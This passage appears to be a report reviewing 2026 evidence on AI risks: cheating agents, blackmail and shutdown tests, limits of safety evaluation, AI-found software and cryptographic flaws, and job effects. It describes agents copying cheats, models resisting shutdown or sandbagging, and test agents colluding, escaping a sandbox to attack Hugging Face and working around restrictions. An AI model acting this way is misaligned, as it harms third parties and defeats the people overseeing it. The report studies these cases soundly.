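He then connected agents in networks of 256, where each agent could see the work of six neighbors, and planted one cheater in each network. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents kept the overall cheating rate to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% when those agents stayed silent.

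Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. The influence therefore seems to have come mostly from the conversation the agent could see, not from a lasting change in the model. The findings are also limited because Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, used only programming tasks, and ran about 80% of the agents on a single model, gpt-5.6-luna. The effect is not inevitable, since Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat.

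The difference between 7% and 94% is awkward for evaluators because most safety tests examine one model at a time, and such a test would have suggested that gpt-5.6-luna usually follows the rules.

### Are the experiments contrived?

Many of these situations would rarely arise in ordinary work. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) points out that, to provoke rare behavior, researchers removed every ethically acceptable way out, nudged models towards a particular response, or announced an imminent shutdown. Anthropic had not seen its models commit blackmail in actual use. Thorstad adds that the shutdown experiment was one study of one task, that it involved no significant harm, and that most of the stubborn resistance came from Grok 4.

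How often AI agents scheme depends heavily on their prompts. Elstner summarizes a study that varied the prompts, tools, stakes and oversight in four realistic settings where an agent could scheme to preserve itself or gain resources. Without special prompting, the rate of scheming was near zero, and the highest result was 3%, for one Gemini model in one setting. Prompts that the researchers designed to encourage independence and pursuit of goals could make the rate very high, but wording from real commercial agents rarely did. *Gram* (2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested Gemini models in 17 simulated situations that gave them a reason to commit sabotage. The models misbehaved about 2% to 3% of the time, often out of what the study calls "overeagerness".

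This criticism applies less to the work on models that protect each other. Dawn Song, who led that work, told Kahn that her team's prompts did not stress the importance of completing the task.

Critics also object that words such as "lie" and "cheat" imply intent. Researchers usually define them by behavior. METR defines cheating by what a model does to its test, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI defines deception as systematically misleading people or other agents about a system's knowledge, plans or capabilities. Neither definition requires a conscious wish to deceive. Bengio goes further when he says that AIs blackmail to avoid shutdown, because he attributes a purpose to them that Anthropic could not establish.

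Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) note in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that a model that overlooks a harm needs different safeguards from one that recognizes the harm and goes ahead. A model's written reasoning offers some evidence of which happened. In the replication of Potter's work, Kimi K2.5 acknowledged a conflict with its instructions and then justified the action in nearly all the transcripts where it misbehaved. But written reasoning can leave out the real causes of what a model does.

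### Misbehavior outside the staged scenarios

The objection that tests are contrived mostly doesn't apply to METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6, because METR was trying to measure how well the model writes software, not to provoke misbehavior. AI developers have also recorded misbehavior in their own work. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6, quoted by the security company NeuralTrust, found that the model took actions that a reasonable user "would likely not anticipate and strongly object to", such as deleting stored data without approval, more often than GPT-5.5 did. That finding came from simulated coding work, but the report also described three real incidents. OpenAI said the absolute rates were low.

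Lynch and colleagues recount another real case, in which a volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a widely used charting library, rejected code that an autonomous agent had submitted. The agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind, a method that resembled the blackmail in Anthropic's fictional emails.

Some tests have affected real systems by mistake, including those behind July's break-ins. In Anthropic's case, a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). In October Anthropic reported further unintended actions on real websites, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. One involved Claude Haiku 4.5, the first Claude model with a perfect score on the blackmail test. It sent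 a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026).

These cases show that such failures happen, but not how often, because nobody knows how many tasks went well. Even a low failure rate can matter at scale. If an agent does something seriously wrong in one task out of 100,000 and people give it a million tasks a day, that will happen about ten times a day. That rate could be tolerable if the failures were deleted drafts in an office, but not if the agent controlled a power grid.

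### Why testing may not settle the matter

If a model behaves well in all of n independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Gemini's perfect record over 1,000 shutdown trials is therefore compatible with a failure rate of about one in 333. Rajamanoharan and Nanda acknowledge that more samples or a modified test might reveal some resistance. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in trials as in use, which is in doubt because models can sometimes tell when they are being tested.

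When Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5, it chose not to publish full results from its tests for blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, Anthropic said the model had often stated that it was being tested, so the company did not trust the results to represent behavior in a real emergency. Yet Anthropic later claimed perfect scores on the blackmail test for its models starting with Haiku 4.5. Improvement on tests that look nothing like the training examples is better evidence of progress than the blackmail score.

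A model's suspicion that it is being tested can distort results in either direction. Claude Opus 4.6 generally followed safety expectations more closely when it suspected a test, according to Anthropic's report on the model, which Upstox quotes. Anthropic called the effect "moderate" and thought its tests were still informative. The effect seems to have gone the other way for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a third of the runs where it failed to comply at once with the original shutdown notice, its reasoning included the possibility that the notice was part of the puzzle. Some resistance to shutdown, like some good behavior, may therefore be an artifact of the test.

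Counting the runs in which a model mentions a test doesn't reliably show how often it is aware of being tested. Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned tests far less often than GPT-5.5 did, Transformer reported. The newer model may have been less aware, or it may just have written less about it. In one Apollo test that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to game, it was completely wrong about what the researchers were measuring in about 70% of the samples, according to Forkast.

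Capability tests can mislead even when the questions are hard enough and the answers haven't been memorized, because a model can hide a dangerous ability by deliberately doing badly, on its own or because someone instructed it to. Evaluators increasingly keep their questions private to prevent memorization, but this doesn't prevent deliberate failure. It is also impossible to tell from a score alone whether memorization has raised it or deliberate failure has lowered it.

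Developers design most of the safety tests for their own models, whereas independent assessment is standard in medicine and aviation, as the Panel points out. Outside evaluators also depend on developers. For example, OpenAI had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 before publication and could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR said OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but it advised the public not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

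### How evaluators could learn more

One of three responses the Panel lists to these problems is to replace fixed questions with changing tests in which a system must carry out a task. These tests are harder to memorize and closer to real work, but they are expensive to build, and few organizations have invested enough in them.

OpenAI has tried a related approach. In *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, its researchers had a new model write the replies in real past conversations before its release. This removes most of the cues that could show the model it is being tested, and OpenAI found that the method generally predicted misbehavior better than traditional evaluations did. It works best for familiar uses, because past conversations can't include the tasks that people will attempt only once a more capable model exists. Even a large sample may also contain no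 example of a very rare failure.

The Panel's next response is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Evaluators can learn from a model's written reasoning if it is legible and reflects what the model is doing. They can also train a simple detector on the model's internal activity. Vaid did this with a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B. On his scale, 0 stood for working alone and 1 for receiving explicit permission to cheat. Agents that saw an accepted cheat scored 0.49, and agents that saw the same cheat without a label scored 0.35. The gap fits his theory that acceptance works as permission, though the margins of error overlap. Outsiders can use such detectors on a closed model only if its developer gives them deeper access than they usually have.

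Anthropic has that access to its own models, but it wrote in *Teaching Claude why* that its audits cannot yet rule out situations in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action on its own. This is the best support for Bengio's claim about testing, because a company that sells these models has a commercial reason to say the opposite.

The remaining response is to keep measuring after release, using incident reports, user complaints and anonymized usage data. This avoids artificial tests and could provide failure rates, which individual incidents can't. But it reveals faults only once a system is in use, so it can't provide the proof that Bengio wants before release. With open-weight models, the developer may never learn of the faults.

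## Cybersecurity: finding and exploiting software flaws

An AI model that does exactly what its user asks can still be dangerous in cybersecurity, because the user may be a criminal. Bengio treats cyberattacks as the misuse to worry about now and biological weapons as one that may come later. The events of 2026 support his view of how fast AI's ability to hack has grown. During that time, companies made most of the decisions about who could use the strongest models and when the public heard about a danger, while governments reacted, sometimes quickly.

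### One skill, two uses

Almost all software contains mistakes. A vulnerability is a mistake that lets an outsider make a program do something its owner never allowed. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a vulnerability, and a patch is a corrected version of the program.

Attackers and defenders both start by reading the code, guessing where it might fail and testing the guess. Attackers then write an exploit and defenders write a patch, though defenders often write exploits too, to prove that a flaw is serious. Developers therefore can't easily train a model to help only defenders. Claude Mythos Preview brought this problem to wide attention. Anthropic says the model is good at cybersecurity because it is good at understanding and changing complex software in general.

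Who gains from faster searching depends on timing. Suppose defenders find a flaw after D days, users need another P days to install a patch, and an attacker finds the same flaw after A days. The attacker can then use it for

W = max(0, D + P − A)

days. If D is 100, P is 60 and A is 200, the attacker comes too late and W is zero. Now let AI make both sides search 50 times as fast, so that D is 2 and A is 4. Defenders still find the flaw first, but attackers have 58 days to use it, because users install patches no faster than before. A head start would help. If only defenders had the model for the first two months, most users would have the patch before attackers began to look.

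The formula leaves out a lot. A patch can reveal the flaw to anyone who compares the old and new versions, so A may drop on the day the patch appears. But developers can also search new software for flaws before they release it, when no user has anything to patch. Anthropic expects AI to produce software with far fewer bugs and hopes to give defenders a lasting advantage. That seems plausible for maintained programs, but less so for old equipment that nobody updates.

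### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not release it to the public. Over the previous few weeks, Anthropic had used the model to find thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's developers), many of them critical, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Human reviewers had missed some of the flaws for decades. According to VPN Central's *Anthropic unveils Claude Mythos Preview but keeps it locked down*, the programs with long-standing bugs included OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, and FFmpeg, a common tool for processing video.

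Only participants in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for organizations that maintain important software, could use the model. More than 40 partners had access, according to VibeCodeHQ's *Anthropic Just Launched Project Glasswing With Claude Mythos*. Willison (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* that the restriction sounded necessary, because the software industry needed time to prepare and other models would soon have similar abilities.

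VibeCodeHQ also relayed Anthropic's statement that more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched at the launch. Anthropic had found the flaws only weeks earlier, so the figure is less alarming than it looks, but it still illustrates why P matters so much. A model can produce thousands of reports in a few weeks, and then people have to confirm each flaw, write a fix that breaks nothing else and get it onto users' machines.

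A well-run project can speed this up. The developers of the Firefox browser used to fix 20 to 30 security flaws a month, but in 2026, with AI models searching the code, they fixed 423 in one month. That count doesn't show how serious the flaws were or how many remain. Firefox normally updates itself, so most users got the fixes without doing anything. A project that depends on two volunteers could hardly have handled 423 flaws.

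The best score on CyberGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to reproduce known vulnerabilities in real software, also rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year. Reproducing a known flaw is easier than discovering a new one, so the zero-days are better evidence of what an attacker could do.

### How long the head start lasted

Anthropic's restriction could help only until its rivals caught up. On 1 September, less than five months after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold. It planned to release the model broadly soon but to limit the strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). At least two companies now had models they considered too dangerous to offer without limits. OpenAI also expected many other models, including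 open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon, and a developer can't control who uses a model that anyone can download.

In June, cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, had already told leaders and businesses to prepare for AI-powered attacks. "The timeline is not years, it is months", they wrote in a statement quoted in NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*.

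On 27 August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, gave a similar estimate in an open letter. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported that they expected hospitals and water treatment plants to be among the targets. They also argued that AI was already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Several signatories sell the AI they recommend for defense, so they profit if customers take the warning seriously. The agencies had reached the same view two months earlier and had no such financial interest.

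### The break-in at Hugging Face

The year's best-documented AI cyberattack had no human attacker. In July, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of about 900 tasks in which an agent must turn a known flaw into a working exploit. OpenAI had reduced its usual safeguards to see what the models could do, and had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another.

METR sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to OpenAI for six days to study what happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents had found one another on a message board they had set up inside OpenAI's infrastructure. Between 8 and 13 July the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work, and one agent sent hundreds of assignments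 to others. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and the credentials for the company's messaging platform, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They then turned back to OpenAI's networks and by 19 July had administrator access to a research cluster. One unreleased model carried out most of this activity, though agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

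The agents did all this to pass a test. Many of them had received impossible tasks, which the benchmark's designers had not intended. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the right answers without hacking, but they believed an automated scorer would read their records and disqualify them. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI put more weight on their search for solutions online. In either case, the agents gained nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make the check they feared.

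Some agents recognized that they were going too far. One reasoned that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and went on to consider its goal, and at least one other refused to join. Bengio had spoken in Geneva of "natural collusion" between AIs, and this episode fits the phrase better than the experiments he meant, because nobody had staged it. But the agents were colluding to get a passing grade, and neither investigation found that they were trying to save themselves or each other from shutdown.

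METR's account is limited because its investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents they called "often-unreliable", and because OpenAI set the period they could examine and could redact non-public information. METR reported that, apart from redactions it flagged, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

### Who knew, and when

OpenAI and Hugging Face have published enough dates to show how slowly the knowledge traveled.

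| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a note for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices message board activity and internet access |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage and later resumes its tests |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board |
| 11 July | Hundreds of agents attack Hugging Face |
| 15 July | GZERO publishes its interview with Bengio |
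| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a break-in |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells Hugging Face and the public |

Bengio spoke before the break-in was public. GZERO Media released the interview a day before Hugging Face's announcement and six days before OpenAI's, and OpenAI had not yet made the connection. Because his warning was not a reaction to the attack, the attack is a fairer test of it.

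Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the intrusion before OpenAI noticed anything. It described an autonomous system that had run thousands of actions, but could not say whose it was. According to Tom's Hardware, Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf said the intruder had browsed cybersecurity datasets instead of looking for anything a human attacker could sell. OpenAI's alert on 19 July was about suspicious activity in its own systems, and investigators found the link to Hugging Face only when they followed it up.

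OpenAI could have acted sooner. The team that saw agents reaching the internet in late May did not make the significance clear to the people who handled the outage in July, and an alert in June did not stop the evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. The knowledge lag in governance therefore began inside the company. Governments were even further behind, because until 16 July they depended on what OpenAI's staff noticed and passed on.

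The case also shows a weakness in restricted release. OpenAI had not given anyone outside the company access to the model that led the attack and did not plan to release it, so selecting customers carefully would have made no difference.

### Claude on the open internet

Anthropic's incidents had a more ordinary cause, a misconfigured test environment. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reported in September that the company had identified four models that reached the open internet during tests. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs.

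In these cases the models did roughly what the testers had asked, against targets they believed were fake. OpenAI's agents broke out of their sandbox, and some knew that their target was real. Anthropic's failure is easier to fix, because correct settings would have prevented it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new filter that blocks escape attempts as they happen and alerts a person. The company had also found other faulty settings that models had exploited, though none had led to damage outside the test environment.

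The incidents in Anthropic's October report on Claude's unintended actions on real websites are harder to blame on bad settings. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies, and the incidents happened in internal use as well as in evaluations. In most cases Claude met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In July, the Philadelphia police received a false tip from Claude about unsolved murders. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune. A false tip that is marked as spam does little harm, but if a developer needs two months to find out that its model has written to the police, an outside regulator has little chance of noticing sooner.

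### Weaknesses in the internet's cryptography

In December the danger shifted from programming mistakes to the mathematics behind encryption. Secure communication online depends on problems that are easy to set and hard to solve. RSA, a widely used system, relies on the fact that a computer can multiply two large prime numbers in an instant but would need an impractically long time to recover them from the product. Another family of systems uses elliptic curves. If someone finds a fast way to solve one of these problems, no patch can repair the algorithm that depends on it, and everyone who uses that algorithm has to switch to a different one.

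Replacements already existed because cryptographers had spent years designing "post-quantum" algorithms to withstand future quantum computers, which could break both RSA and elliptic curves. AI had tested some of these algorithms too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described how Mythos Preview had found an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum system for digital signatures. No production system used HAWK, so the discovery exposed the flaw without putting any system in use at risk.

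On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other agencies announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". In a joint statement published by the NSA, the agencies said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA separately told the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum algorithms. Matishak and Martin (2026) noted in *Feds* that the NSA told the operators to remove several widely used methods without saying that anyone had broken them.

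Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded a day later. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. The NCSC had learned of it from the United States through classified channels. It kept its 2030 deadline for the most important systems, and Whitehouse added that post-quantum encryption already protected about 70% of British internet traffic.

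In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had separately found the weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models, and had promptly reported them to the US government (Anthropic, 2026). They did not disclose the algorithms, their methods or the exact dates of discovery. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) records that the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda had already inferred from the NSA's guidance that common 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people thought, while RSA might remain usable for a while longer. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed by officials or companies, advised people to assume that both elliptic curves and RSA were affected.

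Replacing cryptography takes years. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own switch forward to the first half of 2027. Under an executive order from June, US agencies have until 2030 to protect the exchange of encryption keys in their most important systems, until 2031 for digital signatures and until 2035 for everything else. The delay is worse than it would be for an ordinary flaw, because spies can store encrypted messages now and read them later. Let x be the number of years a message must stay secret, y the years until its owner has switched, and z the years until an adversary can decrypt it. Messages are at risk whenever

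x + y > z

If a hospital sends records that must stay private for ten years and switches to new encryption in 2030, those records are safe only if no adversary can break the old encryption before 2040. Security planners used to treat z, the time until the old encryption can be broken, as the wait for a quantum computer. Since December, they have had to consider that AI could make z much shorter.

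### Did existing institutions cope?

Cryptography offers the best evidence that governments kept pace with AI. The companies reported the weaknesses privately, as security researchers customarily do, and the agencies had standards, deadlines and an executive order ready. In July the cryptographer Matthew Green had written that there "could not be a better time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis", since engineers were already replacing the old algorithms (quoted in Willison, 2026). Nobody has reported a theft or forgery that used the new weaknesses.

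Much of this was luck, because governments had prepared for quantum computers and the same preparation happened to help against AI. They had no comparable plan for agents that break out of a laboratory. The replacements may not last forever, either. Two days before the NSA's announcement, Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on the kind of mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. The attack had no practical consequences, but the company wrote that the result lowered its long-term confidence in that mathematics.

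Officials also communicated badly. Kobie (2026), in *Confused by warnings?*, thought the NSA's call for immediate action contradicted the joint statement, and Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, described a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets. The NSA's call and the joint statement were compatible, because military secrets have to stay secret much longer than a shopper's card number, but ordinary companies could not tell which message applied to them.

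The agencies' speed is hard to judge because the companies have not published when they made their discoveries. The NCSC spoke a day after the NSA, but outsiders cannot tell whether the US government took days or months to warn the public. Some delay may have been wise, since attackers can learn where to look from a vague warning. The companies consulted the NSA about what to disclose and when, but the NSA also collects foreign communications, and broken cryptography is useful for that.

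In all these cases, a company had the decisive information first. Anthropic chose who could use Mythos Preview, and even the European Union waited months for access. OpenAI traced the July attack to its own agents and then told Hugging Face, and the disclosure led to lawsuits and official requests for information. Britain learned of the cryptographic weaknesses only after two American companies had told the US government.

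A legal duty to report would make governments less dependent on companies' goodwill, but it would not have helped in May or June, when OpenAI had not understood what its own staff had seen. It also would not bind developers in other countries. Anthropic and OpenAI pointed out in their joint statement that American labs are not the only ones doing this research, and a foreign government that found the same weaknesses would have good reason to keep them secret.

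## Economic disruption: jobs, wages and who gains

AI can put people out of work even when it works well and follows instructions. In Geneva, Bengio said that AI can do more and more of people's tasks while society carries on with "business as usual", according to CEOInterviews' transcript. Research from 2026 gives some support to concerns about young workers, but it doesn't show that AI has caused mass unemployment.

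"Replacing people" can mean several things. When AI automates a task, the person who used to do it may keep the job and spend the time on something else. In other cases the employer dismisses the person. An employer can also shrink its staff by hiring less. If 200 of a company's 1,000 junior employees leave each year and it hires 160 replacements, it ends the year with 4% fewer of them and no layoffs. Finally, income can move from labor to capital. Labor's share of income is

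s = wL / Y

where w is the average wage, L the number of workers and Y total income. If profits rise faster than pay, s falls even when everyone keeps their job.

### Fewer jobs for young Americans

The best-known evidence of harm comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). They used records from the payroll provider ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could do or speed up.

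Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew about 10% in the other three. The shortfall in exposed jobs, compared with what they would have had at the other jobs' growth rate, is

1 − 0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.19

or 19%. On the same measure it was 15% in July 2025.

This gap arose mostly because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more of them. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks themselves. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment still grew by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, compared with 6% in the whole sample. One possible reason for the difference between young and experienced workers is that language models are good at textbook knowledge,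 which is most of what a new graduate offers, and worse at what people learn on the job.

The three economists don't claim that AI caused the gap. In a 2026 summary, *No Widespread Displacement*, they point out that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked and that it remains when they exclude technology firms. But it shrinks when they account for education, some of it appeared before ChatGPT was released, and it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys.

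### Almost no effect in Denmark

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, had data on who uses AI, which the American team lacked. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They then compared the earnings and hours of chatbot users with those of similar non-users, before and after chatbots arrived. The differences were close to zero, and the study rules out average effects larger than 2% up to December 2024. Most users (85%) put the time they saved into other tasks.

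Young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI fell in Denmark too. But workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not cut back on young workers more than other workplaces did. If AI were replacing beginners, one would expect the decline to be steepest where employers use it.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The Danish records stop at the end of 2024, before AI agents were widely used at work, while the American gap has kept growing since. The comparisons also have opposite weaknesses. Comparing occupations picks up anything that hurts exposed occupations, including a hiring slump unrelated to AI. Comparing workplaces misses any effect AI has on all workplaces, for example if firms without chatbots also stop hiring because they expect to need fewer people.

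A finding of "no effect" may also be too imprecise to reassure anyone. Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, started from surveys in which American workers reported using AI for 4.1% to 6.3% of their working hours and saving 1.4% to 2.2% of their hours. Their calculation can be simplified to

fall in employment ≈ q × D

where D is the share of work time that involves AI and q is how strongly employment responds to it. If employers turned all the saved time into fewer jobs, q would be about 0.36. When Meng and Chen re-estimated one of the American comparisons that had found no clear decline, they could rule out only values above 0.39. The data are therefore compatible with no job losses and with employers cutting as many jobs as AI's time savings allow. The result depends on strong assumptions, such as that every occupation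 responds to AI in the same way.

A small overall effect on employment could still be large for beginners. Suppose an occupation needs 2% fewer workers, and a tenth of its workers are aged 22 to 25. If employers adjust only by hiring fewer young people, employment in that age group falls by 20%. This would fit the American figures, but the Danish workplace findings still count against it, at least until someone repeats that study with newer data. Meng and Chen also note that young workers in the same kinds of jobs suffered similar relative declines around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009, which is a good reason not to attribute the whole 19% to AI.

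### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Hiring in the United States has stalled, but unemployment is low. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. The unemployment rate still fell to 4.0% because the workforce shrank by about 178,000 people, according to *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026). Hourly pay had risen 3% in a year and prices 3.7%, so an hour's pay bought slightly less. One economist told clients that the report was "awesomely strong" because most people who want a job have one. Job growth can stall because employers don't want more staff or because they can't find any, so the payroll figure is poor evidence for or against an effect of AI on jobs.

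Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 job cuts that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The count leaves out hiring freezes and positions that employers leave empty. In June, the bank used its own model to estimate AI's net drag at about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries. It also estimates that construction jobs tied to data centers are 319,000 above their normal trend, though that work ends when the buildings are finished.

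The count could also be too high. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned of "AI washing" (false or exaggerated claims about AI) and thought the problem particularly acute in layoffs. A company that hired too many people or lost customers may prefer to tell investors that it is automating. Monthly figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas give some reason for suspicion, because they change too sharply to reflect changes in AI's ability to replace people. Employers cited AI for 38,579 cuts in May, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026).

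Some announcements also describe what managers expect, not what AI has already done. Procter & Gamble, for example, plans to use automation to cut its supply-chain staff by 20% to 30% by 2030. In Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), Challenger and the labor-data firm Lightcast suggest a sensible test, which is whether a company names the work AI will change. But this test would miss jobs cut to fund AI. Andy Challenger pointed out in April that companies are moving money from salaries to AI, whether or not AI can do the work.

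The largest cuts may come in a recession. Goldman Sachs expects AI to displace about one in 11 workers, and companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns, Lichtenberg reported in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (2026). A calm labor market would then be weak evidence that the danger is small. The workers affected would also differ from those in the payroll study. Lichtenberg's *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (2026) reports that, among displaced workers, those aged 35 and over have been hit hardest, and that finding a new job takes about five weeks longer.

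### From under 1% to a tenfold economy

Much of the disagreement among forecasters comes down to two numbers:

productivity gain ≈ share of work affected × average cost saving

The economist Daron Acemoglu predicts that AI will add less than 1% to total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labor and capital) over ten years. For example, if AI made 5% of the economy's work 14% cheaper, productivity would rise by 0.7%. If it made 25% of the work 28% cheaper, productivity would rise by 7%, about the same as the increase in world GDP that Goldman Sachs forecast in 2023. This calculation leaves out new products and faster research. If AI speeds up science as much as METR thinks it speeds up work at Anthropic, low forecasts made this way will be wrong.

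The UN Panel describes an extreme scenario in which machines can do nearly everything. Output rises about tenfold, but once AI performs more than about 80% of tasks, real wages fall sharply and labor's share of income drops from around 60% towards zero. People are well paid while the economy needs them for tasks machines can't do. When few such tasks remain, everyone competes for them, and no employer pays a person more than a machine would cost for the same work. With ten times the output, workers as a group would earn less than today only if their share fell below 6%, but in this scenario they lose nearly all of it.

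The scenario assumes that machines can replace people in almost every task and that companies can build enough of them. If even a few essential tasks still needed people, the result would change, because the people doing them would become more valuable. Forecasts of unemployment vary just as widely. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to 10–20%. The end of that period is still years away, but unemployment has so far shown no sign of such a rise.

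In a recent survey of economists, AI researchers and forecasters, described in a note in the Panel's report, the median economist expected productivity to grow by 1.2% a year by 2030, and by 1.9% to 2.0% if AI advanced rapidly. Most of the disagreement remained when the experts assumed the same progress in AI. They differ mainly about how labor markets absorb the technology, so better benchmarks won't resolve most of the disagreement.

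### The productivity J-curve

Economists also disagree about what today's weak productivity figures mean. Companies have to reorganize before AI makes them more productive, as factories did when they switched to electricity. Statisticians count the cost of reorganizing but mostly don't count the results as output.

If a firm has 100 workers producing 100 units and assigns five of them to redesign its work around AI, output drops to 95 and measured productivity falls by 5%. If the redesign later makes everyone 15% more productive, all 100 workers together produce 115 units. On a chart, productivity dips and then climbs well above its starting point, roughly in a J shape.

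Humlum and Vestergaard see the early part of the J-curve in Denmark, where employers had invested in training and oversight with no measurable effect on pay or hours. A company at the bottom of the curve looks just like one that has wasted its money, so the J-curve can explain why large gains could still come, but it can't show that they will.

### Who gains

Even if the gains come, they may not go to workers. The UN Panel thinks AI may narrow differences in skill among people who do the same task while widening gaps between firms, between countries, and between labor and capital. A few companies control the best chips, cloud services and models, and firms in every other industry have to pay them. Well-paid occupations are unusually exposed to AI, unlike in earlier waves of automation, and this could change which voters demand protection.

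History gives some reason for optimism, since about 60% of employment in the United States in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940. But that change took 78 years, too long to help someone who needs work this year. More recently, Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbot users who switched occupations saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than other employed workers did. This is hopeful, but it is only a correlation, and too few users switched to raise the average.

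### What governments can see, tax and insure

Official statistics can be slow to show changes in hiring. American household surveys are too small to track 22-to-25-year-olds in particular occupations precisely, so Brynjolfsson's team used data from a private payroll company. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) now updates the figures every month. The Census Bureau asks businesses whether they use AI, and 25% of workplaces do. It broadened the question in November 2025, so older answers aren't comparable. The Panel wants countries to update their statistics and AI developers to share data. Most of the evidence comes from rich countries, but two thirds of the world's workers live elsewhere.

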